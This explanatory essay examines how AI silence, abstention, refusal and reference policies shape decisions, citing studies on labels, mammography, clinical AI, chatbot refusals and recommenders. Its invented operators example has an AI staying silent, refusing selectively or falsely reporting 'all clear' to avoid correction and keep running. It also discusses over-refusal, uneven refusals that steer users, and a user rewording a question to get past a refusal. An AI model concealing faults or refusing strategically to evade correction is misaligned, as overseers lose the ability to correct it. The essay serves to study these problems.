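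The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp, which was much harder to miss, and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. Participants learned in advance that checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines. The stamp was missing from four of the sixteen false headlines and from all the true ones, so its absence had a likelihood ratio of 0.25 for the claim that a headline was false. The share of people willing to pass on unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8% in the control group to 36.2% in the group that saw stamps.

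A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on twelve of the sixteen true headlines. A missing stamp was now equally likely for true and false headlines, which makes the ratio exactly 1. The extra credibility of unstamped headlines disappeared, as the model predicts. The effect even reversed slightly, with the odds of sharing an unstamped headline about 20% below the control group's. Perhaps a plain headline looks doubtful beside one marked true, or perhaps people who chose to share verified headlines were less willing to share others as well. Either way, the missing stamp changed behaviour even though the designers had made it uninformative. The sharing was hypothetical in both groups.

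Researchers have more recently looked for the same pattern with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which contained images made or altered with AI. For two of the three groups, they labelled three of those six images as either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". They then asked whether the event in each post had happened. The labels lowered belief in the labelled posts by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019.

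That increase was 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for AI images, where it was not statistically significant. The study was too small to establish a difference between the two increases. If the difference is real, most of the added trust went to authentic photographs, where it was warranted.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar increase from two survey experiments with 11,044 people, but *It Works When It Works* found only "limited evidence" for one. A missing label probably has a real but small effect on someone scrolling through posts. Operators who have installed a reporting system and are watching for a report have more reason to notice when none comes, so their situation is closer to the one with the red stamps.

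### Unmarked mammograms and dropped checks

An older experiment in breast screening is closer to the operators' problem because it compares a silent tool with no tool at all. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and nineteen others later saw the same cases without them.

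| Cancers in the test set | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers judged six of the cancers to be probably invisible. Excluding those six raises the figures in the last row to 33% and 54%, which is still a large gap.

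The comparison is weaker because the researchers added the second group only after the first one's results surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. The group with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, which missing marks can't explain. That 9-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but if we treat it as a rough guide to how the groups differed anyway, subtracting it from the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers leaves about 16 points.

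The readers also had a decent reason to trust a film that the software left unmarked. All twenty who used the software had taken part in an earlier trial of it, in which roughly one unmarked case in seven was a cancer. In the new set it was one in three, and the researchers hid the change so that readers would behave as before. The absence of a mark was therefore much worse evidence that a case was healthy than in the first trial, where it had been fairly good evidence. Trusting the software did help with the unmarked healthy cases, of which these readers correctly cleared 94%, against 88% for readers without the software.

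Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched a film less thoroughly when it had no marks, in which case the software displaced some of their own checking. Or they may have noticed something odd and then inferred that it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true. Readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, but someone who knows that a second opinion is coming may still not search fully.

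In the operators' case, skipped audits alone could account for the whole effect of silence. Suppose a full audit leads to a correction 60% of the time when there is a fault, and the operators do only one audit in three after installing the system. The probability of a correction then falls to 0.60 / 3 = 0.20, the same as the figure for a silent AI, even if nobody infers anything from the silence.

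The operators may still have been right to cut back on audits. If the system reports 80% of faults and they act on 95% of its reports, they correct 76 of every 100 faults. The reduced audits catch another 4 of the 20 it doesn't report, for a total of 80, compared with 60 when the operators relied on full audits alone. With an AI that never reports anything, the reduced audits would catch only 20. The same reduction in auditing is therefore sensible with the first AI and disastrous with the second, and the operators can't tell from a morning without reports which one they have.

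A permanently silent AI can reduce auditing even when operators know it never speaks and don't mistake its silence for good news. Some operators will go on auditing as they did before. But a company may have let two of its three auditors go to pay for the system, and learning that the system never speaks doesn't bring them back. Operators may also assume that whoever bought the system has taken charge of the problem.

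### The default stays in force

Suppose the operators used to meet every Monday to decide whether to keep the system running. When the company adds the reporting channel, it abolishes the meeting, and the system now keeps running unless somebody orders it offline. A silent week leaves it running. If the company had instead decided that the system would shut down each Friday unless somebody renewed it, the same silence would have taken it offline. The AI does nothing in either case, and a rule that someone else wrote determines the outcome.

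Studies suggest that defaults can have a large effect on what people choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on willingness to donate in which 82% of participants chose to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The default of not donating seems to leave people alone, since nothing happens unless they act, but it moved the result 37 percentage points from what people chose when asked directly, compared with 3 points for the seemingly pushier default. The same paper cites a finding by Madrian and Shea that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was preselected, against 50% when it wasn't.

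Pooled studies give a better idea of the typical effect than these striking cases do. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to a summary from Columbia Business School, where several of the researchers worked, this means people pick a preselected option about 27 percent more often when there are two options.

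How far to trust that average is disputed. Journals are more likely to publish an experiment in which a default worked than one in which nothing happened, and this biases the pooled average upward. The confidence interval doesn't correct for the bias, because it reflects uncertainty only about the studies that were pooled, not about those that went unpublished. Critics of the wider research on nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) have strongly emphasized this problem. *The Limits of Defaults* itself notes that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent than early results suggested.

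So the true average may well be lower than 0.68. For judging baselines, the variation is a bigger problem than the average. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that the effect of defaults differs substantially from study to study, so we can't measure it once and subtract it whenever an AI stays silent. Any correction would have to be measured with the particular operators, under their company's own rule.

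### Silence that cannot be tailored

There is still a good argument for treating silence as special. To steer someone, an AI normally has to adapt its behavior to the circumstances, for instance by reassuring a nervous operator or withholding a report that would get it shut down. An AI that is always silent can't do this, because it sends the same empty output to everyone, whether or not there is a fault. Its condition and aims therefore can't affect what the operators receive. A falsely reassuring AI, by contrast, could choose its words for each listener. Someone who worries that a capable system will search thousands of possible messages for the one that works has reason to prefer a system that is always silent.

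A permanently silent AI doesn't choose when to stay silent, so if its operators make a mistake after hearing nothing, the AI didn't stay silent to cause that mistake. This is a real safety property that would benefit many proposals for limiting AI influence, but it doesn't mean the silence has no effect. A broken smoke alarm is also silent in every fire, and people who rely on it are worse off than if they had known they had no alarm.

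A fixed rule of silence can easily be chosen for its effects. An assistant that talks freely about the weather, the accounts and its competitors' products but never about its own faults is following a fixed rule, but somebody chose which subject it avoids. A designer who knows that operators leave a quiet system running can choose permanent silence for that reason. No single silence would then be tailored to anything, but the policy as a whole would be tailored to keep the system online. An AI that could choose its own policy once and then stick to it could do the same.

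Harms's quantum coin avoids this problem because neither the AI nor its designer picks the minute in which the AI freezes, and a freeze is equally likely with or without a fault. But an operator who asks whether the system is working and gets no reply for a minute doesn't know about the coin. How strongly the silence suggests a fault to the operator depends on why similar systems usually fail to answer, and one common reason is that they are broken.

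## How refusals and abstentions change decisions

Suppose the system instead replies, "I will not comment on my own condition." The operator now knows that the system hasn't crashed and that some rule stopped it from answering, which the operator could not have learned from silence. In the invented case, operators correct 40 faults in 100 after a refusal, compared with 20 after silence and 60 with no reporting system. Some operators go back to auditing after a refusal because they know no report is coming. Others no longer have the staff for an audit, or assume that the manufacturer is dealing with the matter, which would explain why the figure stays below 60.

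As with silence, what an operator can infer about the fault from a refusal depends on when they think the system refuses. If it declines every question about its condition, a refusal is no evidence either way. If it declines 90% of the time when there is a fault and 10% of the time when there isn't, a refusal should raise the operator's estimate of the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69. Similarly, when a spy agency will "neither confirm nor deny" a story, that answer protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide.

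People can also guess the rule behind a refusal from its wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models and sorted the reasons the models gave for refusing. Of the refusals, 70% described the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules or policies, and 1% cited a lack of ability. Li and colleagues didn't test how people react to these reasons, but people plausibly act differently depending on which one they're given. An operator who is told that the system can't read its own logs will probably read them. One who is told that company policy forbids an answer might call the manufacturer, and one who is told that the question is improper might drop it.

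Many refusals contain advice. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it did so, for instance by supplying safer information. If refusal is the baseline, all of that advice counts as having no influence. Refusals also vary so much between models that defining the baseline as "a refusal" doesn't specify what the person would hear. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%.

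### An AI that defers to clinicians

An abstention ought to be milder than a refusal, because the AI doesn't judge the request. Designers use abstention in a technique called selective prediction, in which an AI shows the predictions it is likely to get right and withholds the rest. They usually evaluate such systems by simulation:

team's answer = the AI's prediction, if it gives one; otherwise the person's own answer

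The simulation takes the person's answers from records of people working without the AI, so it assumes that hearing an AI abstain has no influence.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, using 45 written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient may have any combination of them or none. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions about each patient.

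Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, the researchers introduced a prediction model and randomly split the clinicians into two groups. One group saw the model's score for each of the three conditions. The other group saw the same scores, except that a message saying the model "defers to you" replaced some of them, mostly wrong ones. The researchers identified the wrong predictions by checking them against the true diagnoses, which no hospital could do in advance. To make the filter less perfect, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

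| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Illnesses left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Absent illnesses treated anyway | 40% | 55% | 41% |

These figures cover only the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the model mostly got wrong. Withholding those predictions removed almost all of the needless treatment they caused, but did not help the patients who were ill. The rise in untreated illness from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Anyone who looked only at accuracy might therefore have concluded that abstention was harmless.

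The measured effect of wrong predictions also depends on the baseline. Clinicians who saw wrong predictions left illness untreated 10 points more often than clinicians working alone, but 1 point less often than clinicians who saw an abstention. A researcher who used abstention as the baseline would conclude that wrong predictions cause needless treatment but don't affect people who are ill.

Before the clinicians saw any deferrals, the survey required them to pick out the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Nobody told them that a deferral was good news. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain everyone fully understood, and a clinician who chose the right statement may still have forgotten it soon after. But the abstention wasn't neutral even with this instruction, which is more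 than most users of a deployed tool are likely to get.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found no disease, or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. If the tool rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may treat it and stop looking. The operators could make the same mistake with a system that reports on nine components and abstains on the tenth.

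Neither explanation fits perfectly, since both would lead clinicians to prescribe less for everyone, including patients without the disease, yet needless treatment barely changed (41% against 40%). It fell from 36% to 28% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but rose from 40% to 43% among physicians, who also left more illness untreated. On these figures, the physicians became worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, rather than just more reluctant to treat. The groups were too small to put much weight on this, and even the estimates for the whole sample are very uncertain (the 95% interval around the 41% runs from 19% to 68%).

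The order of the cases is a bigger weakness. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see the bad predictions, but the cases without AI always came first. The two randomized groups left nearly the same share of illness untreated, 41% and 42%. If clinicians got worse at spotting illness as the survey went on, the result would look similar. Fatigue would be an odd explanation, because needless treatment stayed at its original level in the group that saw abstentions, but the design can't rule it out. A third group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether clinicians got worse over time.

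Experience with decision support tools may make clinicians less likely to leave illness untreated when an AI abstains. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool in their practice, the rate of untreated illness was only 2 percentage points higher with abstentions than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the 181 who hadn't. But the experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference. The experiment was also an online survey lasting about 20 minutes, with no patient waiting and no colleague to ask.

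Even so, these results match the finding that readers missed more cancers on mammograms the software had left unmarked. Unlike the mammogram software, which was silent, this software disclosed that it was abstaining, but the disclosure apparently didn't solve the problem.

### Deferral notices on wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred on all 80, and its own guess was wrong for half of them, so the guesses alone were no better than a coin toss. Participants learned about the AI and practised with it on ten examples. They then saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions:

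| Message beside the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, plus its guess | about 59% |

(Bondi and colleagues state the first two figures. The other two follow from averages that they give for pairs of conditions.)

A deferral notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no message. Bondi and colleagues believe people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Adding the AI's guess cancelled most of the gain, because people tended to follow the guess when they were unsure, and the photographs that confused them had often confused the AI too. When the guess was wrong and appeared without a deferral notice, people were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

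A notice of abstention helped people looking for zebras but hurt clinicians looking for pneumonia. This may be partly because Bondi's AI either showed or withheld its only prediction, while the hospital tool showed some predictions about a patient and withheld others. Jabbour and colleagues emphasize this difference. The comparison conditions also differ. The clinicians had no AI in the baseline cases, but the people who saw no message in the wildlife experiment already knew about the AI and had practised with it, so their condition is closer to having an AI that is present and silent.

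Abstention could therefore be better than silence but worse than having no AI, as a refusal is in the invented case. The two experiments used tasks too different to establish that order, but their results don't contradict each other.

The photographs without a message may also have misled people a little. Participants weren't told that the AI had deferred on every photograph, so someone who had just read "AI model deferred" beside several of them could reasonably assume that an unmarked one was easy, as some readers assumed that headlines without a warning were true. If so, part of the 3.5-point gain arose because people did worse without the message, not because the notice helped them. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to carry over to other datasets or uses, and the hospital experiment suggests they were right to be cautious.

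### When a chatbot refuses

The clinicians had to decide on the spot, but someone whose chatbot refuses can rephrase the question, ask another chatbot or give up. Researchers rarely see what people end up doing. They can much more easily measure how much people dislike the refusal.

Users dislike refusals a good deal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' responses to their prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. When an ethical refusal was paired with an ordinary answer, it won only 4% of the time. However, these voters could compare the refusal with another response. A person using a single chatbot can't, and may well judge the refusal less harshly.

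*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled the replies more closely. The researchers gave 480 people a series of questions to put to a chatbot, each with an assigned motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants rated a pre-written reply to each question, which could be a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, "partial compliance" or a full answer. The assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings. People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings on positive measures, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

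Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design principle, meaning a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and that never states that the AI is refusing. This has a serious drawback. People may have minded it less because they didn't notice that the AI was holding anything back. An operator who asks about a fault would get a page of general remarks about maintenance and may believe they have their answer, whereas after a flat refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. A developer that trained its model to maximise user satisfaction could easily end up with refusals that please people because they are hard to detect.

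Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user they interviewed preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage", because she could at least tell from a blunt refusal that something she had written had triggered it. But she had felt shame the first time she got one, and another user compared it to losing a friend.

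These people responded in different ways. One moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which didn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. Another was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. A third came to understand the refusal but still felt that nobody could help. Users can also sometimes get an answer by rephrasing the question. In *Silenced by Design* (2026), an essay on refusals as a form of censorship, El Touny describes a user who asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. The model refused on safety grounds, then answered a reworded version of the question.

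These are a few volunteered stories, so we can't infer from them how common each reaction is. None of these studies followed people to a decision about a treatment, a vote or a legal problem. Zheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour by asking participants how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but this measures a stated intention about the chatbot rather than a decision about the matter they had raised. The evidence that not getting an answer changes decisions still comes from studies of clinicians and of people sorting photographs, and in both cases the AI abstained rather than refused.

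Limited evidence suggests that refusals affect beliefs directly. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the style of reply strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive behind the question. People may come to think a question should be refused partly because the AI refused it. If so, a person in a baseline where the AI refuses has already picked up a moral opinion from the AI.

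### Different refusals for different people

AI refusals depend heavily on the subject and also on the model, so people do not all face the same treatment. The models that Li and colleagues tested failed to comply with 95% of prompts about violent crime and 92% of those about sex-related crime, but only 47% of those asking for specialised advice. One small Llama model complied, at least in part, with 8% of the harmful prompts, and a version of Qwen3 with 38%.

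A question's apparent purpose also affects whether a model answers it. Zheng and colleagues gave nine models the same harmless-looking questions with innocent or malicious motives attached. The models often answered when the motive was innocent and used some form of refusal when it was malicious. That is sensible behaviour, but a chatbot cannot check a motive that somebody types in. A person who mentions a good reason is therefore more likely to get an answer than someone with an equally good reason who doesn't think to mention it.

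El Touny reports that Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise public material about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza, and cited blocked content. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised it. One person's test of four products is weak evidence of how these companies generally treat the subject, but it is enough to raise her question about someone whose employer or country allows only Copilot.

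Uneven refusals can steer people even if each one looks cautious on its own. Suppose an assistant explains the side effects of one medicine but refuses to discuss those of its rival. Patients who ask about both will hear bad things about only the first, and some will choose the rival for that reason. If refusal is treated as the neutral baseline, the assistant's influence appears to come entirely from its honest answers about the first medicine. Someone who wanted to reduce that influence would make the assistant refuse those questions too, although answering the questions about the rival would also fix the imbalance.

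### Is refusing the safer act?

A refusal is sometimes obviously justified even though it isn't neutral. One of the prompts in the study by Li and colleagues asked how to paralyse someone with a knife. Refusing to answer protects the potential victim by making an attack harder for the person who asked.

A more general argument is that an AI that might be wrong should keep its opinion to itself. The figures from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough test. Take 100 cases in which an illness is present and 100 in which it is absent, and let one untreated illness be w times as bad as one needless treatment. The total harm is then:

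- 41w + 55 if the clinicians see the wrong predictions
- 42w + 41 if the AI abstains
- 31w + 40 if there is no AI

On these figures, abstaining does less harm than showing the wrong predictions as long as w is below 14, so it is better unless untreated illness is far worse than needless treatment. That threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the tiny difference between 41 and 42. Jabbour and colleagues think that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. Abstaining does more harm than having no AI, whatever the value of w.

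The hospital may still be right to keep the tool. The calculation covers only the decisions on which the model was mostly wrong, and its other 107 predictions were right 91% of the time on average. The benefit of those predictions could easily outweigh the harm from the abstentions. But to find out, the hospital has to count that harm, and the usual simulation sets it to zero.

An AI that chooses which questions to refuse can tailor what people hear, which weakens the argument that a refusing AI can't deceive anyone because it makes no claim about the world. If the operators ask ten questions, and the AI either answers honestly or refuses each time, it can choose among 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of answers and refusals. It might answer nine questions truthfully and refuse the one whose answer would have led to a correction. Fixing the refused subjects in advance would prevent this, but somebody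 would still have to pick the subjects, as with a fixed rule of silence.

The main advantage of an explicit refusal is probably that people can see it and go elsewhere, but this only helps if they have somewhere else to go. The user who eventually agreed with ChatGPT's advice to seek help lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and told Tang and colleagues he was lucky. Another user was reluctant to call the 988 crisis line because she feared it would track her location or that police might come to her door. Some people had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get professional care or didn't trust it, so a referral sent them back to the option they had already ruled out.

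Most of the professionals still favoured referral. One could think of no other reliable way to keep the AI's response ethical, because nobody knows how a person in crisis will take anything else it says. Another pointed out that someone who gets only a phone number may feel the AI is hanging up on them. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court but take little account of the person's situation.

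## Comparing with a reference policy

A recommender has to put something at the top of the feed when a user opens the app, because an empty screen would look like a fault. Similarly, the sensible comparison for the car on the motorway is a car that follows the road. In such cases, definers often replace the null policy with a reference policy, which is some other behaviour chosen as the standard. They then no longer need to claim that silence or refusal leaves people alone, because a reference policy may influence people as long as the definer finds that influence acceptable.

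In the operators' case, the company might choose honest reporting as the reference policy. Silence would then have an influence of 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75, whereas its influence compared with an idle AI is zero. The negative figure seems to describe better what silence does to the operators, but only because the company has already decided that the AI ought to report its faults.

### A random feed as the natural course of events

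In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues imagine an ideal user who can see and process all existing content and has full control over how their own tastes develop. Any changes this user went through would count as natural. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user whose feed is random. This user still sees only a few items at a time, but no algorithm chooses them for a purpose.

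Their method needs records of what past users saw and clicked on, along with an assumed rule for how people with given tastes choose between items. From these, a model learns to predict how tastes would develop under a feed that nobody has deployed yet. The distance between the predicted tastes and a set of trusted or "safe" ones is then

D = Σ E[ value of the chosen item under current tastes − value of the same item under safe tastes ]

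where the sum runs over time. Suppose a recommender has turned someone into a fan of conspiracy videos. A video worth 9 to them now, but only 2 to the person they would have become with a random feed, adds 7 to D. A recording of an opera that they have learned to love would add just as much if the two values were the same, because D measures only how far tastes have moved.

Carroll and colleagues use two sets of safe tastes, those the user started with and those the user would have developed with a random feed. They train a recommender to maximise

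engagement + ν₁ × (value under starting tastes) + ν₂ × (value under random-feed tastes)

The designer chooses the weights ν₁ and ν₂, and the experiments give all three terms equal weight. All the users are simulated. Their tastes are points on a circle and start near 130°. Users tend to adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Those with tastes around 80° and 270° choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users there.

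| Recommender | Engagement | D from starting tastes | D from random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

(The values of D follow by subtraction from totals in the paper.)

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users strongly away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. The penalty almost eliminated this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The negative number means users would have enjoyed their items slightly more with their starting tastes than with the tastes they actually had.

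Carroll and colleagues treat the sum of the three terms as a better proxy for true value than any one of them, and the penalty raised that sum from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked and can't show that a random feed is the right standard.

A real company would also have to estimate D with its learned model, because it can't observe tastes directly. In one test, Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised recommender inside such a model and used the same model to evaluate it. The model estimated this manipulative recommender's total at 7.17, about twice the true value of 3.36, though it still ranked the penalised recommender far higher.

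The random feed also changes people. In the simulation, tastes under a random feed stay fairly spread out but drift towards the opposite region from the one the unpenalised recommenders favour. This drift is unsurprising because the simulated users adapt to what they expect to see, and under a random feed they come to expect a random sample of the catalogue. If three quarters of the catalogue were celebrity gossip, the "natural" user would be someone who had adapted to seeing mostly gossip. On a real platform, what people upload probably depends on what earlier recommenders rewarded, so a random feed could pass on the influence of the systems it is supposed to exclude.

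Carroll and colleagues point out that the users in a company's records have already spent time with an earlier recommender, which may have pushed their tastes to extremes. A forecast that starts from today's tastes would miss this effect, so the researchers describe a second model, which estimates a user's tastes on the day they joined and replays the user's history under a different recommender. This is a better starting point, though another platform may well have shaped the user's tastes before then.

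Carroll and colleagues don't claim that either reference is correct. They describe combining the two as hedging their bets, and they admit that the list of safe changes is incomplete. The person who came to love opera has moved away from both references, so the method penalises the recommender that introduced them to it. Adding "learning to love opera" to the list would fix this case, but it would require someone to specify which preferences are good after all.

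### Training on effects that bypass people

Farquhar and colleagues put the reference into the altered score that removes the AI's reason for changing people. With Z for the delicate part of the world, such as a user's preferences, the score of an action a is

score(a) = expected return if the AI does a, while Z develops as it would under the default action ā

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward by paths that don't go through Z.

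In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent is heading for an ice cream that is melting. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get the 10 points. The researchers treat the person's position as the delicate part and hold it at its current value when scoring actions. Pushing the person then gains the agent nothing, because its actions are scored as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the fixed value is updated to the new position and the agent takes the short path.

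The designers must supply what Farquhar and colleagues call a "natural" distribution for preferences. They can choose a policy they trust and simulate how preferences would develop under it, write down a rule for how preferences usually change, or freeze preferences as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. Experiments on real users can't replace that simulation, because beyond a single time step they can't identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions.

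To remove the incentive, the values given to Z must not depend on the AI's action. An absurd default can meet this condition as well as a sensible one, but the choice of default still affects how the system behaves. Suppose the operators' AI has to decide whether to begin a week-long job, which earns 10 points if it finishes and loses 5 if the operators interrupt it to correct a fault. The delicate part is the operators' decision whether to interrupt. If the default is silence, the score uses a 0.20 chance of correction, and starting the job is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 5 = 7. If the default is an honest report, the score uses a 0.95 chance, and starting the job is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25. One system starts the job and the other doesn't, although neither has any incentive to influence the operators.

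Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't remove the influence. A careless driver has no wish to hit pedestrians but may hit one anyway. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a simulated recommender, in which users grow more interested in the topics they see. They tried three assumptions about users' preferences: that they change as they would under a random recommender (the trusted policy), that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at each step, or that they stay fixed. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, even when it has no incentive to influence them. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

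Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world stable if such unmotivated influence does it little harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions, but they acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove. It looks doubtful in the operators' case, because a system with no interest in what the operators decide could still word a routine status message so badly that they overlooked a fault.

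Cutting the path through people also removes the incentive to help them. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built a game in which one agent sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to another, which then bets on the number. The sender normally earns points when the bet is right, though in one round in ten it can earn more from a particular wrong bet. They trained the sender with a path-specific objective that ignored its effect on the bet. Every signal then earned the same reward, so the sender learned nothing, and the other agent had no information to bet on. The same would happen to the operators' AI if its reward depended only on what they did. An honest report, silence and a false reassurance would all get the same score, so training would give it no reason to mention the fault.

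### Deception relative to a reference

Sahbane and colleagues also tried an approach that permits influence in general but blocks deception. They use a definition from Ward and others, under which an AI deceives a person about a claim if it intentionally causes the person's decision, the person falsely believes the claim, and the AI doesn't believe it. The definition refers only to behaviour. A person or AI believes a claim if they act as they would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

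The word "intentionally" introduces the reference policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its definition of intention with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money because he would no longer have wanted to start the fire if the money had been guaranteed. He would still have wanted to start it if the car's destruction had been guaranteed, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

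The formal version compares the agent's policy π with a policy π̂ from a reference set, REF(π), which contains policies the agent could have followed instead. An outcome is intended if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

where U is the agent's utility, and if fixing anything less would not be enough. In other words, the agent preferred π to π̂ because of that outcome.

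What an agent intended can therefore depend on what is in the reference set. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose users each prefer either comedy or drama. It can also show addictive content, which everyone watches. It earns 1 point for each user who watches, and it shows everyone the addictive content. Ward and colleagues conclude that it intends to make people watch, which seems right. Against a reference that shows everyone comedy, their formula gives the same result, at least for drama fans. The reference earns only 0.5 points per user on average, but it matches the recommender's score once we guarantee that the drama fans watch.

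But if the only reference is a policy that gives all users what they like, that policy also earns 1 point per user. The inequality then holds before we fix anything, so the recommender didn't intend to make anyone watch. A more helpful alternative can therefore make it harder to show that the addictive policy had a manipulative purpose.

The same thing happens with a false statement to the operators. Suppose the AI has a fault and says "all clear". To keep things simple, the operators always leave the system running after "all clear" and always correct it after a fault report. The AI earns 2 points if it stays running and 1 point for an accurate report, so the lie earns it 2. The operators now falsely believe that there is no fault. The AI would have said "all clear" in any case, so under the definition it doesn't believe this itself. Only the intention remains to be checked:

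| Reference policy | Points with a fault | Points if the operators leave it running regardless | Is "all clear" deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Always says "all clear" | 2 | 2 | No |
| Stays silent, and operators leave it running | 2 | 2 | No |
| Stays silent, and operators audit and correct it | 0 | 2 | Yes |

Compared with an honest reference policy, the lie is worth telling only because it keeps the system running. If the system were guaranteed to keep running, honesty would score higher (3 points against 2), so the AI intended to keep it running and its statement was deceptive. Compared with a reference policy that always says "all clear", the lie changes nothing, because the operators would have left the system running anyway. The AI therefore can't have told the lie in order to change something. The operators hear the same words and overlook the same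 fault whichever reference we use.

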